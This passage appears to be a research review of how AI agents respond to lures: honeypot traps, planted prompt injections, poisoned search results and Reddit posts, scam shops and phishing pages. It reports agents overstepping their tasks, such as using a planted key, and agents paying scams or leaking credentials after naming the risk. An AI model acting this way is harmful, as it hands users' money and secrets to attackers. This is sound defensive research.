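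Alerts helped most when people could easily check the agent's work. For a web search, the share of people who noticed a problem rose from 9.8% with the initial warning to 50% with the interrupting alert. When the agent secretly inflated a price while choosing travel options, the share rose only from 7.9% to 15%. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to effort, since comparing travel options takes much longer than checking a search result. Some people who missed the attacks trusted the agent more after seeing reminders or alerts, because they took them as a sign that somebody was keeping the system safe.

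## Do AI models act on the suspicions they state?

AI models often don't act on the suspicions they state, at least on a questionnaire. In a test of 21 models, those that wrote that something might be a trap still marked the trap for attack 73.4% of the time. This is the best-known measurement of the recognition–action gap. But the questionnaire gave the models little reason to hold back, so the result is much weaker evidence that they lack wariness.

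Prinos, Brush and Denton ran the test, *Honeyquest for LLMs*, for the security company Horizon3.ai. The company presents the results in *Hacking the Hackers* (2026), a white paper for security executives. The models answered the same questions as the 47 people in the original Honeyquest, so those people's task affects how to interpret the comparison.

### How Honeyquest works

*Honeyquest* shows participants 174 short texts that an intruder might see while exploring a web application. They are lists of files, settings files for a web server, or records of messages between a browser and a website. Eighty are neutral, 23 contain a real weakness, and 71 contain a planted trap, sometimes next to a real weakness.

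Participants can mark lines they would like to examine or attack as "exploit" and lines they want to avoid as "trap", or leave everything blank. They never interact with a real system, and nobody tells them whether they were right.

People fell for the trap in 37% of their answers to texts with traps, meaning they put an exploit mark on the planted line. They put a trap mark on it in only 15%, and in the other 48% they marked only other lines or nothing. So when people left a trap alone, they usually hadn't identified it as one. They may have overlooked the line or found it uninteresting rather than been wary of it.

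### Models and people compared

The 21 models came from 10 providers and gave 10,962 answers, or three per model for each text. In every category, they fell for traps about twice as often as people did.

| Where the trap was | Models that fell for it | People who fell for it |
|---|---|---|
| List of files | 82% | 42% |
| Web server settings | 87% | 54% |
| Messages from a website | 84% | 36% |
| Messages to a website | 70% | 30% |
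| All traps | 78.5% | 37% |

The models also marked 77.6% of the real weaknesses, compared with 44% for people. *Hacking the Hackers* therefore describes the models as both better attackers and easier to deceive than people.

Every model fell for traps more often than the average person, at rates from 61% for Kimi K2 Thinking to 92% for four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6. The white paper concludes that more capable models are no better at resisting traps. That is fair for the list as a whole, but within two families the later versions fell for fewer. The rate dropped from 92% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 77% for Opus 4.7 and 73% for Opus 4.8, and from 82% for GPT-5.4 to 72% for GPT-5.5. The later versions may have been warier or may just have marked fewer lines.

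According to the white paper, models also took the most obvious bait 83 to 100% of the time. In the original data, people marked bait of this kind for attack 46 to 66% of the time, so it worked well on them too, though less well than on the models. The white paper appears to misreport the figures for people as how often they recognised the bait.

### How often did suspicion change the answer?

When models voiced suspicion of a trap, they attacked it 73.4% of the time and avoided it 20% of the time. They presumably left it unmarked in the remaining 7% or so.

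The 73.4% is slightly lower than the overall rate of 78.5%, so suspicion may have had some effect. If models voiced suspicion in half of their answers, they must have attacked in about 84% of the others. The difference would be about 10 percentage points, which is small given that suspicion ought to determine whether a model attacks.

The white paper also reports that, across the 21 models, how often a model voiced suspicion did not predict how well it avoided traps (correlation +0.08, p = 0.73). This comparison between models doesn't show whether a given model was more likely to avoid a trap when it suspected one. With only 21 models, the true correlation could also lie anywhere between about −0.4 and +0.5.

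Claude Opus 4.8 mentioned a trap in 98% of its reasoning and fell for 73% of the traps, while Llama 4 Maverick mentioned one in 10% and fell for 68%. At least 71% of Opus 4.8's answers therefore both mentioned a trap and attacked one. If those mentions were genuine recognition, the gap between what this model recognised and how it acted is very large.

But Opus 4.8 may have reached 98% by mentioning traps in nearly every answer, including those about neutral texts. The white paper doesn't report how often it voiced this suspicion about the 80 neutral texts, so we can't tell whether it was recognising traps. In the original study, people put trap marks on 9% of neutral texts.

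The white paper's own examples also raise doubts about what counted as recognition:

- Claude Opus 4.8 marked a trap after writing that nothing in the text looked like deliberate bait. This is an ordinary mistake, with no gap between what the model suspected and what it did. If the researchers counted recognition by looking for words like "bait", they would have counted this denial.
- Kimi K2.5 described two lines as decoys and then marked a different line, which was the trap. It was suspicious, but not of the line it attacked.
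- Claude Opus 4.7 wrote that an old software version might be a honeypot but was "worth probing". In the original Honeyquest, that version is one of the real weaknesses, so marking it was correct.

The clearest example is in a diagram, where a model calls a file an obvious honeypot and marks it for attack anyway. Such cases evidently occur, but the 73.4% may also include many answers like the three above, which would make the real gap smaller.

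### A task that rewards marking everything

Suppose a model thinks a line has a 90% chance of being a trap, and attacking it earns 10 points if it is a real weakness. If touching a trap carries no penalty, marking the line gains 1 point on average, so the model should mark it. If touching a trap loses 10 points, marking the line loses 8 points on average, and the model should mark it only when the chance of a trap is below 50%. If touching a trap loses 100 points, perhaps because it ends the whole intrusion, the model should mark the line only when that chance is below about 9%.

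A model that writes "this is probably a honeypot" and then marks the line as a target is inconsistent only if there is a penalty for attacking honeypots. In Honeyquest, no alarm goes off and the next text appears whatever the answer. The instructions for people said that traps waste time and set off alarms, which gave them an imaginary penalty to consider. *Hacking the Hackers* doesn't quote the prompt for the models, so it is unclear whether they were also given one.

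hrbrmstr (2026), in *Rethinking Cyber Deception for AI Attackers*, a blog post about the study, describes the task as marking which lines looked worth attacking and which looked like traps. If the prompt was close to that, it asked how the lines looked, not what the model would do about them, and a good trap looks like both.

The scoring also favours marking many lines. In the original study, an answer counts as falling for a trap if any exploit mark lands on the planted line, and as finding a weakness if any lands on the weak line. Someone who marks every line for exploitation therefore falls for every trap and finds every weakness. Honeyquest points this out, but it hardly mattered for people, who marked every line in only 0.19% of their answers and placed 1.8 marks per answer on average. It could matter a great deal for models, and the white paper doesn't report how many lines they marked.

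People also had reasons to stop early. Each mark took a click, and answering all 174 texts took most of an hour, whereas a model can add another line to an answer with almost no effort. The tutorial also told people to give their next move, not an exhaustive list. Even so, some said afterwards that they had thought it "better [to] mark too much than too little".

Signal detection theory gives a rough idea of how much of the difference this could explain. People marked 44% of real weaknesses and 37% of traps, a d′ of about 0.18, which is barely better than guessing. The models marked 77.6% and 78.5%, a d′ of about −0.03, so their marks contained essentially no information about which lines were traps. The big difference is in the threshold, because the models needed about one standard deviation more evidence than people did before they would leave a line unmarked.

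This calculation is crude because it pools different people and different lines, and people may have left some weaknesses unmarked because they didn't know them. But it suggests that the models could have both found more weaknesses and fallen for more traps because they marked more lines. To tell whether the models were better at finding weaknesses, we would also need to know how often they marked lines in neutral texts. People marked something to exploit in 44% of those texts.

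Nobody could have scored a high d′, which measures how well a judge tells real weaknesses from traps, on this test. The designers modelled many traps on real weaknesses, and wrote that people often can't tell them apart from the text alone. They told participants that they didn't know whether one tutorial example was real. A judge who can't tell the two apart can only sensibly attack both or neither, depending entirely on how much harm comes from attacking a trap compared with missing a real weakness.

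### Why decoys didn't distract the models

Defenders often hope that a trap will draw an intruder away from real targets. *Honeyquest* tested this by showing people the same real weakness with and without a trap nearby. In 216 comparisons, people marked the weakness 87 times without the trap and 68 times with it, a 22% drop. The models marked the weakness 9.9% more often with the trap, but the difference was not statistically significant.

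The white paper attributes this to an AI attacker working on many things in parallel, so that it goes after both the bait and the real target. hrbrmstr similarly contrasts the models with a human under time pressure. Neither explanation fits the test very well, because the models gave each answer in a single turn without tools, so they had no attacks to run in parallel, and people had no time limit. A simpler explanation is that people were choosing a next move, so a tempting new option could replace another, while a model listing everything worth trying could add the new option without dropping any.

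The order of the marks would help here, even for a model that marks everything, because participants numbered their marks by what they would attack first. When people fell for a trap and also marked other lines, they put the trap first only 36% of the time. The white paper mentions a test of which lines the models marked first but doesn't report the result.

There is some evidence that models behave differently when their actions are limited, as an intruder's are in a real attack. In *Optional Traps* (2026), a small model attacked a simulated web service and could send at most 25 requests. With decoys present, it went straight to a real leaked key and finished in six requests without touching a decoy. The researchers ran each setup only once, and the model may have ignored the decoys without suspecting them, so the result shows only that a model doesn't always take all the bait it sees. hrbrmstr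 points to a conflicting result from the company Tracebit, in which telling AI attackers that there might be decoys sharply reduced their success.

The Honeyquest result is still useful to defenders because it suggests that many models will be attracted to a trap. But defenders can't assume that a live attacker who expects to get caught will touch 78.5% of traps. In *Beyond Guesswork*, Kahlhofer and Krieger (2026) write that methods for measuring how well deception works are still underdeveloped. Kahlhofer was the lead researcher on the original Honeyquest.

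### Do stated reasons drive the answer?

The costs may not explain everything. Some models may have chosen their marks separately from writing their reasons, so that a suspicion in the text did not affect the marks.

The fixed form each model had to fill in could explain part of this. A language model writes its output in order, so if the form put the marks before the reasons, the reasons couldn't have affected the marks. They would have been explanations after the fact, like Riley's memory of an accelerating blip. The white paper doesn't specify whether the marks or the reasons came first.

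Instructions can also override a judgment that a model can make. In a 2026 experiment, a researcher gave 11 models reasoning questions, including some that had no answer or were too ambiguous to answer. In some versions, the prompt told the models to answer every question with a letter and not to claim they had insufficient information. Eight of the 11 did clearly worse with this instruction, even when the rest of the prompt was harmless. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score fell by about 27 percentage points.

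The main damage was that the models became less willing to decline questions. DeepSeek V4 Pro normally declined every unanswerable question. When the prompt combined the instruction with a threat to the model's survival, it declined only 15.7% of them but did almost as well as before on answerable questions. Threats without the instruction made almost no difference.

The finding matters in practice because companies commonly give their models instructions like this. It shows that one line in a prompt can stop a model from using an ability it has. But the instruction ruled out the correct response, so a model that had identified a question as unanswerable may have picked a letter only because it was following the instruction. The finding therefore doesn't show that the model's answers were disconnected from its reasoning.

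A Honeyquest prompt that told models to behave like attackers could have had a similar but milder effect. If so, the models most affected by the "always answer" instruction should also have fallen for the most traps. The four models in both tests don't fit that pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 hardly changed under the instruction, but both fell for 92% of the traps, while GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 got clearly worse under the instruction and fell for 82% and 73%. Four models are too few to settle the question, but being able to say "I can't answer this" evidently doesn't make a model avoid traps.

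### Recognition that doesn't reach the decision

A model may also register a problem internally without acting on it. The best evidence comes from questions with no answer. For example, the cotangent of −540° is undefined, but a model may answer 0. In *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, Du and Hu (2026) asked whether such a model fails to register that the question has no answer, or registers this and answers anyway.

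As a model processes a question, it computes a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, that it uses to produce the answer. Du and Hu recorded the hidden states for matched sets of answerable and impossible questions in mathematics and programming. They removed the variation common to answerable questions, such as topic and format, then took the average difference between the two groups to get a single direction in the space of hidden states. They could then classify a new question as answerable or impossible by how closely its hidden state matched this direction.

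The method worked well in all 11 models tested. Given one impossible and one answerable question at random, it would rank them correctly about 94% of the time. The information needed to tell them apart was present before the model began its answer.

Du and Hu then tested whether this signal could affect behaviour by adding the direction to the hidden state, or subtracting it, while the model was writing. In Mistral-7B, adding it made the model treat answerable questions as invalid, and subtracting it made the model answer questions it had previously identified as impossible. Both effects were 33 to 44 percentage points more common than with a random direction. Results in the other three models were less consistent, and large changes sometimes turned the output into nonsense. The method didn't work at all for mathematics in Qwen3-14B.

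To explain why the signal so often goes unused, Du and Hu compared it with the direction that models use to refuse harmful requests. The average cosine between the two was 0.087, on a scale where 1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones, so the models' trained refusal behavior seems to make almost no use of the signal. They call this a routing failure, meaning that the information exists but doesn't reach the part of the model that could act on it.

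The comparison with refusal is less convincing than the experiments that changed the hidden state. A model asked for the cotangent of −540° can say that the value is undefined without refusing the question, and there is no obvious reason why that should depend on whatever makes it decline to help with a crime. Du and Hu also found the direction that separated answers that acknowledged the problem from those that didn't. Its cosine with the impossibility signal averaged about 0.40, so the signal was loosely related to what the models did.

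There are several reasons to be cautious about concluding from this that models detect traps internally but can't act on them. One is that hidden signals can be less impressive than they look. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) shows that, on one widely used set of questions, a simple program that uses only the words can predict which questions are answerable almost as well as a hidden-state method. This is less of a problem for Du and Hu, who used matched questions and checked for effects of length and difficulty, but not every study takes such care.

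The signals also don't always carry over from one kind of problem to another. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues, 2026) reports that a method trained to detect missing information in one set of mathematics problems worked on others, scoring 0.77 to 0.97 on the same scale, where 0.5 is guessing. Methods trained on questions nobody knows the answer to worked poorly on mathematics, although the researchers consider the reason unresolved. Du and Hu's method of changing behaviour was weaker when a question was unanswerable only because a passage left something out. A planted trap is even less like an undefined cotangent, because there is something to find and the problem is who put it there.

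The models in Honeyquest also differ from Du and Hu's in a more basic way, because they stated their suspicion in their answers. A hidden signal that never reaches the output doesn't explain why the suspicion appeared in one part of the answer and not in another.

There is also evidence that models' internal signals affect their decisions under the right conditions. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) gave models 1,000 multiple-choice questions with an extra option for not answering. The prompt said that some questions might have no correct answer and told the models to choose the extra option to avoid an error. The models' confidence helped to determine when they chose it. Honeyquest also had an option for caution, the trap mark, but models had less reason to use it if the prompt didn't make mistakes matter.

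### Does training for thoroughness cause the gap?

Training could well have taught models to investigate every lead. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) explains a similar incentive with factual questions. If a scoring rule rewards correct answers and treats a mistake the same as no answer, a model should always guess, because a guess might be right. Penalising mistakes changes that incentive. By the same logic, a model that is rewarded for every weakness it finds, and not penalised for touching a decoy, should learn to try everything. Its suspicions wouldn't reduce its reward either, so it would have no reason to unlearn them and could keep writing them down while ignoring them.

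This is plausible, but none of these studies tests it. hrbrmstr suggests that the models' need for rewards makes them bad at resisting bait, but offers no evidence. To test this properly, researchers could train copies of the same model in the same way, except that some copies would lose points for touching a decoy, and then check whether the gap is smaller in those copies.

The Honeyquest results only hint at why models fall for traps. Kimi K2.5 fell for 92% of traps and Kimi K2 Thinking for 61%, although both come from the same developer. Something about how developers build or train models must matter, but these two models differ in too many ways to show what. WhiteRabbitNeo and Foundation-Sec, two small models with extra training in security, fell for 72% and 63%, both below average. If training to find weaknesses were the main cause, they might have fallen for more traps than average,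 although their small size could also have affected the result.

One piece of evidence from Du and Hu points away from later training as the cause. They compared six models with earlier versions that had not yet learned to follow instructions. The earlier versions already had a signal for impossible questions, and it was already largely separate from the direction for refusal. Across the six pairs, the cosine between the two was on average only 0.037 higher after later training, and the largest change was 0.110. So in that setting, later training didn't break a link between recognising a problem and declining to answer, because hardly any link existed beforehand. If the same is true of traps, rewarding models less for thoroughness may not be enough, and developers may have to teach them directly to act on what they notice.

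## What do lures do to agents doing legitimate work?

Lures usually make an agent do extra work, and sometimes they make it fail or do harm. The outcome depends largely on whether the agent stops following a lure once it has started. The models in Honeyquest only marked lines on a questionnaire, but *AgentLSD* tested agents that had tools, a task and half an hour to finish it.

The tasks were capture-the-flag puzzles, a standard exercise in security training. Each puzzle is a small web application with a hidden flaw, and an agent that exploits the flaw obtains a secret string called a flag. The researchers built 11 new puzzles so that no model could have memorised the solutions. They ran the puzzles in pairs of versions, one clean and one with a trap, adding one lure at a time and leaving the flaw, solution and flag unchanged. They completed 605 clean runs and 3,061 runs with a trap.

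With the standard prompt, agents captured the flag in 41% of clean runs. GPT-5 did best, with 32 flags in 55 runs. A lure can't make an agent fail a puzzle it would have failed anyway, so the main results cover only the five puzzles that agents solved most often. Most of these results come from three models that the researchers could run on their own machines, because testing GPT-5 in full would have cost too much.

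### Five kinds of trap

The researchers grouped their 14 traps into five families by the mistake each was meant to cause:

- Goal hijack replaces the agent's objective with a false one. One trap was a note giving the address of an admin area that had nothing to do with the solution.
- False authority makes a hint look more official than it is, such as a label directing the agent to a setup page for details.
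- False validation makes something false look confirmed. One example was a note about what flags look like, with a fake flag in it.
- Exploration bait advertises something that seems worth opening, such as an old backup file that might give admin access.
- A time sink leads to pointless extra work, for instance by showing the agent an unexplained parameter to test.

Goal hijack and exploration bait did the most damage. They typically made GPT-OSS 120B, the weakest of the three models, miss between half and two-thirds of the flags it would otherwise have captured. Time sinks and false authority had little effect on success, though the experiment included only one false-authority trap.

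Nearly every family of lures made agents work harder. Agents that still captured the flag typically needed about 20 more turns (calls to the model) and about 2,000 more tokens (short pieces of text) of reasoning. Without a lure, most solutions took 10 to 30 turns and 1,000 to 3,000 tokens, so a lure could add as much work as the puzzle itself. Some lures added almost no work, but a fake error page added 39 turns to a puzzle that Gemma-4 31B normally solved in about 10. Gemma still solved the puzzle every time.

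Some of the extra work may simply come from having more text on the page. The researchers expect that effect to be small, but they didn't run a version with harmless text added. They also ran each combination only five times and reported no significance tests.

### Touching a decoy and recovering from it

Many of the traps led to decoy pages that recorded every visit. The table compares runs in which the agent visited a decoy page with runs in which it didn't. The first column gives each model's success on the same five puzzles without traps.

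| Model | Solved without traps | Trapped runs with decoy contact | Solved after contact | Solved without contact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 Flash | 96% | 57% | 87% | 85% |
| Gemma-4 31B | 88% | 39% | 70% | 92% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 76% | 47% | 28% | 65% |

DeepSeek visited decoys most often but did just as well when it had. GPT-OSS visited them less often and usually failed afterwards. DeepSeek captured the largest share of flags despite the traps, yet a ranking based only on decoy visits would have rated it the most vulnerable model.

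The difference seems to lie in what the agents did next. DeepSeek and Gemma wrote a burst of extra reasoning when they reached a decoy and spent a median of about 4 steps on decoy pages. GPT-OSS wrote less extra reasoning and spent a median of about 14 steps, with no rule like the surgeon's five-minute limit to make it change course.

But contact may be a result of failure as well as a cause, because an agent that is already stuck will try more addresses, including decoys. Gemma solved one of the five puzzles in only two of its five clean runs. If it also visited more decoys on that puzzle, its success rate after contact would be lower even if the decoys did no harm. The comparison between clean and trapped runs is more reliable because the researchers decided which runs had a trap. It suggests that all three models did worse with traps, GPT-OSS by far the most.

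The researchers also tried a prompt that laid out a structured way of working and listed common flaws with ways to test for them. It raised success only slightly and didn't change their conclusions about the traps. Working more systematically therefore gives little protection, but the prompt didn't mention deception, so this result doesn't show whether a warning would help.

Recovering from a decoy helps in a puzzle, where the decoy only wastes time. But on a company's network, using a honeytoken sets off an alarm before the agent realises what it has used.

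### An honest agent with the wrong key

*Optional Traps*, a set of small experiments from November 2026, included an agent with the legitimate job of fetching records from a service. Its instructions contained a valid key, but it opened a debugging page, found a planted key there and used that one instead. The service then locked it out.

As at PocketOS, the agent could have avoided this by staying within the limits of its task, even without spotting the trap. To defenders, the agent resembles the confused employee Symantec warned about. *Optional Traps* recommends treating contact with a lure as strong but not conclusive evidence, and responding with easily reversed measures, such as a 15-minute block.

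This was a single run with a very small model of 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). In another single run, with a 9.7-billion-parameter model, the legitimate agent saw the planted key and left it alone, but it never completed its task either.

The larger model was also the attacker that ignored every decoy, because a real leaked key was available and the decoys were off its route and offered nothing it still needed. When the defenders replaced the leaked key with a planted one, the smaller model used it in 19 of 20 sessions. The two tests used different models and tasks, so they aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that an agent is most likely to take a lure placed where it expects to find something it needs. For an honest agent, such a lure might be a password file in the folder of a failing backup.

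### Obedience and belief

Suppose the agent repairing the backup reads a log that somebody has tampered with. If that person added an instruction to send the company's passwords to an outside address, and the agent follows it, the agent has obeyed someone with no right to give it orders. If the person instead forged an entry showing that an engineer fixed the backup last night, and the agent closes the case, its mistake is believing the entry. Nobody told it to stop, and stopping would have been right if the entry were true.

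An agent can often avoid obeying instructions it shouldn't by never taking orders from the material it is working on. There is no such simple rule for what to believe, because an agent has to trust most of what it reads to do its job.

A lure can both deceive an agent and give it an instruction, as when the agent believes that a planted order came from its employer. The published examples from AgentLSD's two most damaging families of traps each refer to something false and include an instruction to check it, so the results don't show whether the falsehood or the instruction did the damage.

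Recent models rarely obey planted orders that have nothing to do with their task. *On Task, Off Track* (2026) compared such orders with prompt injections that steered the agent towards a wrong result on its assigned task. The table shows how often each succeeded on AgentDojo, a widely used set of office-style tasks.

| Model | Unrelated goal | Wrong result for the user's task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.7% | 3.4% |
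| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.0% | 5.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 1.5% | 6.2% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.7% | 13.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.8% | 13.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash | 2.2% | 16.4% |

The second column can reflect obedience as well as belief, since a prompt injection can still contain an instruction. But all six models were more vulnerable when the attacker's aim resembled the model's own task, and a test that used only unrelated instructions would have made them look nearly immune.

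An agent that resists an attack may still fail to finish its task. In *INFUSE* (2026), another test of prompt injection, attacks succeeded in 8.4% of runs with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 33.8% with GPT-4o mini. But Haiku's task completion fell further under attack, from 75.0% to 52.6%, compared with a fall from 77.5% to 62.6% for GPT-4o mini. *AutoRedClaw* (2026) found a similar pattern in two coding agents. Attacks succeeded 23.3% of the time against Codex running GPT-5.4 and 16.7% against Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4.5, but Codex completed 70.0% of its tasks under attack and Claude Code only 36.7%.

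These are only two comparisons, between models that differ in many other ways. But if the more resistant agents drop the whole task when they see a planted instruction, an attacker who can put text in front of them can still stop their work.

### One false document

The clearest evidence about belief comes from research agents, which search the web repeatedly and then write a long report. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) gave such agents 100 research tasks and added false documents to what their searches could find. The documents presented evidence for a false conclusion, usually as a research paper from a respected institution, and contained no instructions.

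Without a false document, none of the reports adopted the false conclusion. With just one, an average of 54.7% did. It made little difference whether the false documents appeared near the top or the bottom of the search results.

The models behind the agents could have identified the documents as false. Zhu and colleagues kept a document only if five models, each with a search engine, all judged it misleading, and three of those models also ran the agents. Yet those three often missed the falsehoods when asked to write a report.

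Checking other sources sometimes helps a thorough agent here. *Security of Deep Research Agents* (2026), a survey of such attacks, cites work in which cross-checking often diluted the effect of a single planted page. The attack became much more effective when the attacker could add one page to the results of every search, so that the planted pages supported each other. Another test the survey describes put one unreliable website among real search results, and the attack succeeded up to 90.5% of the time. Misinformation that was hard to verify did the most damage. That may also explain why one document was enough for Zhu and colleagues. Some of their documents described studies or organisations that don't exist, so few honest pages would discuss them.

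An attacker can also plant text on sites that agents already use, without building a convincing website. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) found in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* that agents researching common topics keep returning to the same pages on sites such as Reddit and Wikipedia, where almost anyone can add a sentence. When the researchers planted text throughout one Reddit forum, agents cited it at rates of 30 to 53%, although it made up at most 4% of what they retrieved. Excluding all user-written pages stopped the attack but made the reports worse, because much of that content is useful.

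Attackers exploit belief in a similar way with malicious software packages. A coding agent setting up a project is supposed to follow the project's setup instructions, so a rule against taking orders from documents would stop it from working. But a package named in those instructions may not be what its name suggests. According to *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (2026), coding agents run the installation command without inspecting the package's contents. Models can also make up a package name, and an attacker can then publish malware under it. *YUL* (2026), a proposal for protecting coding agents, cites a test of 16 models in which at least 5.2% of the packages they recommended didn't exist.

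### Scam shops

On a scam website, an agent can do harm by doing exactly what its user asked. In *ScamWorld*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) rebuilt 363 reported scam websites, including fake shops, rental listings and investment schemes. They gave agents ordinary requests, such as booking the rental, and made sure that a sign of the fraud appeared before the last step. They also built 53 genuine sites in the same way. The table shows how often each model completed the site's final step, such as making a payment.

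| Model | Final step on scam sites | Final step on genuine sites |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 11% | 94% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 18% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8 Flash | 18% | 100% |
| Kimi K3 | 23% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 26% | 96% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 35% | 100% |

The second column shows that all six models could tell many scams from genuine sites, since a model that refused everything would have scored badly there. Luna's lead over Haiku is smaller than it looks, because both warned the user in 79% of the scam tasks. Luna scored lower mainly because it more often stopped or got stuck for some other reason.

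In one glaring failure, five of the six models invested the user's $200 on a site that promised a return of 8,000% after 450 days and displayed a fabricated endorsement from Elon Musk.

In 45% of the cases in which an agent fell for a scam, it had mentioned a specific risk first, another instance of the recognition–action gap. Agents that voiced a concern and went ahead usually justified it by pointing to the user's request. They treated "book this rental" as permission to accept whatever terms the site imposed, including a deposit to a private person's account. Other agents told the user that the same kind of request didn't cover those terms. The agents that paid were obeying the user, but had misjudged what the user had agreed to.

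The agents rarely looked for more evidence. Only 13 of the 492 runs that ended in a scam included a visit to the site's terms, reviews, contact or "about" page. Wu and colleagues also let Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8 Flash consult other websites, and neither did so in 100 runs. Bob made this kind of outside check when he asked his colleagues about the fake IT email.

Telling three of the models that their payments were real and irreversible barely changed how often they fell for scams. That counts against the idea that agents fall for scams only because they think nothing is at stake, unless the models didn't believe what they were told.

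The rates depend on how the researchers built the sites. On about half of them, the researchers added a sign of fraud that the original page didn't show, so real scams may be harder to catch. Wu and colleagues also didn't test people on the same sites.

### Phishing pages

A model's resistance to phishing can vary widely between tests. On ScamWorld's sites for stealing logins and card details, GPT-5.6 Luna took the final step 6% of the time. In *CredLeakBench* (Ahmed, Fioresi and colleagues, 2026), it gave away private information on 49.9% of phishing pages when the user had supplied the link and asked it to sign in. The *CredLeakBench* pages were less obviously suspicious. Some differed from the genuine page by one letter in the address, or only in lacking an encrypted connection.

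Ahmed and colleagues also ran a second version in which the agent only had to sort an inbox and nobody asked it to sign in. Each phishing case had a genuine counterpart. In the table, "leaked" means the agent sent private information to an unauthorised page, and "completed" means it submitted the form in the genuine case.

| Model | Leaked when asked to sign in | Completed when asked to sign in | Leaked when sorting inbox | Completed when sorting inbox |
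|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19.9% | 86.3% | 1.8% | 36.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.2% | 93.4% | 1.8% | 11.7% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 40.6% | 99.9% | 9.4% | 45.3% |
| GPT-5-mini | 45.8% | 87.5% | 14.1% | 56.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 49.9% | 90.6% | 20.3% | 40.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 66.5% | 97.3% | 40.1% | 55.7% |

A seventh model, Llama-3.1-8B, leaked in 76.7% of the cases in which the user asked it to sign in.

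Every model leaked less when sorting the inbox, but none of the six in the table became better at telling phishing from genuine requests. If each refusal is treated as a judgment that the page is phishing, GPT-5-mini's d′ is about 1.25 in both versions, so only its threshold for refusing changed. Claude Opus 4.8's d′ fell from about 2.0 to 0.9.

It is debatable whether agents in the inbox version were wrong not to sign in. A sensible assistant asked only to sort the mail might well leave a genuine login request for its employer to handle, so the low completion figures there may partly reflect good judgment about the limits of the task.

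A better response to a phishing email about a real bill is to ignore the link and pay on the company's own site. Ahmed and colleagues tested whether agents would do this by giving them the site's genuine address, either in their stored account details or in an earlier email. GPT-5-mini succeeded most often, in 27.7% of cases. Claude Opus 4.8 leaked nothing in this test but also never completed the task.

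*I Strongly Suspect This Website Is a Scam* (Roy, Halder and colleagues, 2026) reports even higher leak rates. Without any guidance on privacy, agents gave scam sites highly sensitive data, such as social security numbers, in 54.5% of sessions with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 93.1% with Gemini 3 Flash. The same agents leaked nothing on ten harmless sites that asked for the same information. The researchers' conclusion from this, that the agents don't just fill in every form, is doubtful. A harmless site can't produce a leak if the word means data reaching an attacker, and if it means submitting the data at all, the agents failed at legitimate work on all ten sites.

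Old phishing emails are too easy a test for current models. In *AgentPhishing*, Tan, Li and Zhao (2026) gave six email agents messages from public collections, and the agents handled every one safely. They then had another AI model write new emails and repeatedly revise its approach based on what had worked on each agent. The revised emails used only ordinary persuasion, with no fake system messages or orders to ignore instructions. In one, a supposed colleague chatted about a shared project and then asked for an access token so he could finish setting up a connection.

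Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash held up fairly well against these emails, while Qwen3.7-Plus, Kimi K2.5, Grok 4.20 and GPT-5.4 often missed them. Qwen and Kimi also frequently did what the emails asked, more often than Grok and GPT did. Of nine other agents the researchers tested, four caught fewer than 10% of the phishing emails and complied with more than 45%. A perfect score on known lures is therefore weak evidence of how an agent will do against an opponent who learns from the agent's mistakes.

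### Cues that nobody planted

Agents can also be very sensitive to cues that give no order and aren't false, such as nudges, which are changes in how someone presents a choice. *AI Agents Are Sensitive to Nudges* (2026), published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in June, studies this sensitivity. Dolan (2026) reports on the study in a news article, *AI models are far more susceptible to misleading nudges than humans*. The study's earlier version, *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (Cherep, Maes and Singh, 2025), describes the method in detail.

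Cherep and colleagues compared 14 models with people who had played the same game. Players choose one of several baskets of prizes and try to end up with as many points as possible. They can spend points to see how many of each prize a basket contains. In some rounds the game offers one basket as the default, suggests a basket, or reveals some of the information for fewer points.

People accepted the default about 88% of the time, and several models did so 99 to 100% of the time. When the game made unhelpful information cheaper, people went along with it 57% of the time, and most models did so 83 to 100% of the time. People took a basket suggested at the start 35% of the time, and many models took it much more often.

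These figures don't all show bad judgment. The default was the basket with the most prizes, so accepting it was usually a good choice. In the 2025 version, people's average score rose from about 161 points to 175 when they had a default, and GPT-4o mini's rose from 143 to almost 180. The early suggestion also came with a free look at the suggested basket's most plentiful prize, which is some reason to choose it. The response to unhelpful information is stronger evidence of bad judgment, because following it gained the models nothing.

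The game involved no deceiver, so it doesn't measure wariness, but it does show how little it can take to steer an agent. A scam shop can preselect an option as easily as an honest shop can. Models that reasoned at length before choosing sometimes behaved more like people, but the researchers estimated that running agents this way could cost 30 to 100 times as much.

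## Can wariness be taught to an AI agent?

A single sentence in a prompt can make an AI agent warier, but making it better at telling lures from legitimate items is much harder. Developers can reword the prompt, give the agent cases based on experts' experience, train it on lures, or arrange its work so that a mistake does less harm. Rewording a prompt costs almost nothing and training costs a lot, but either can simply make the agent refuse more legitimate items as well as more lures.

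### Asking whether an email is suspicious

A small change in a prompt's wording seems to help models tell phishing from legitimate email. In *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues tested five models from around 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The models detected phishing much better when the researchers asked whether an email was suspicious than when they asked what its intention was, and the rate of false alarms did not rise. On a larger set of 381 emails, Claude 3.5 Sonnet detected 97.25% of the phishing emails and raised no false alarms.

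The models learned nothing about phishing from the question, so they must have already had the knowledge without fully using it. Wash's IT experts were in a similar position until a link in the email reminded them of phishing.

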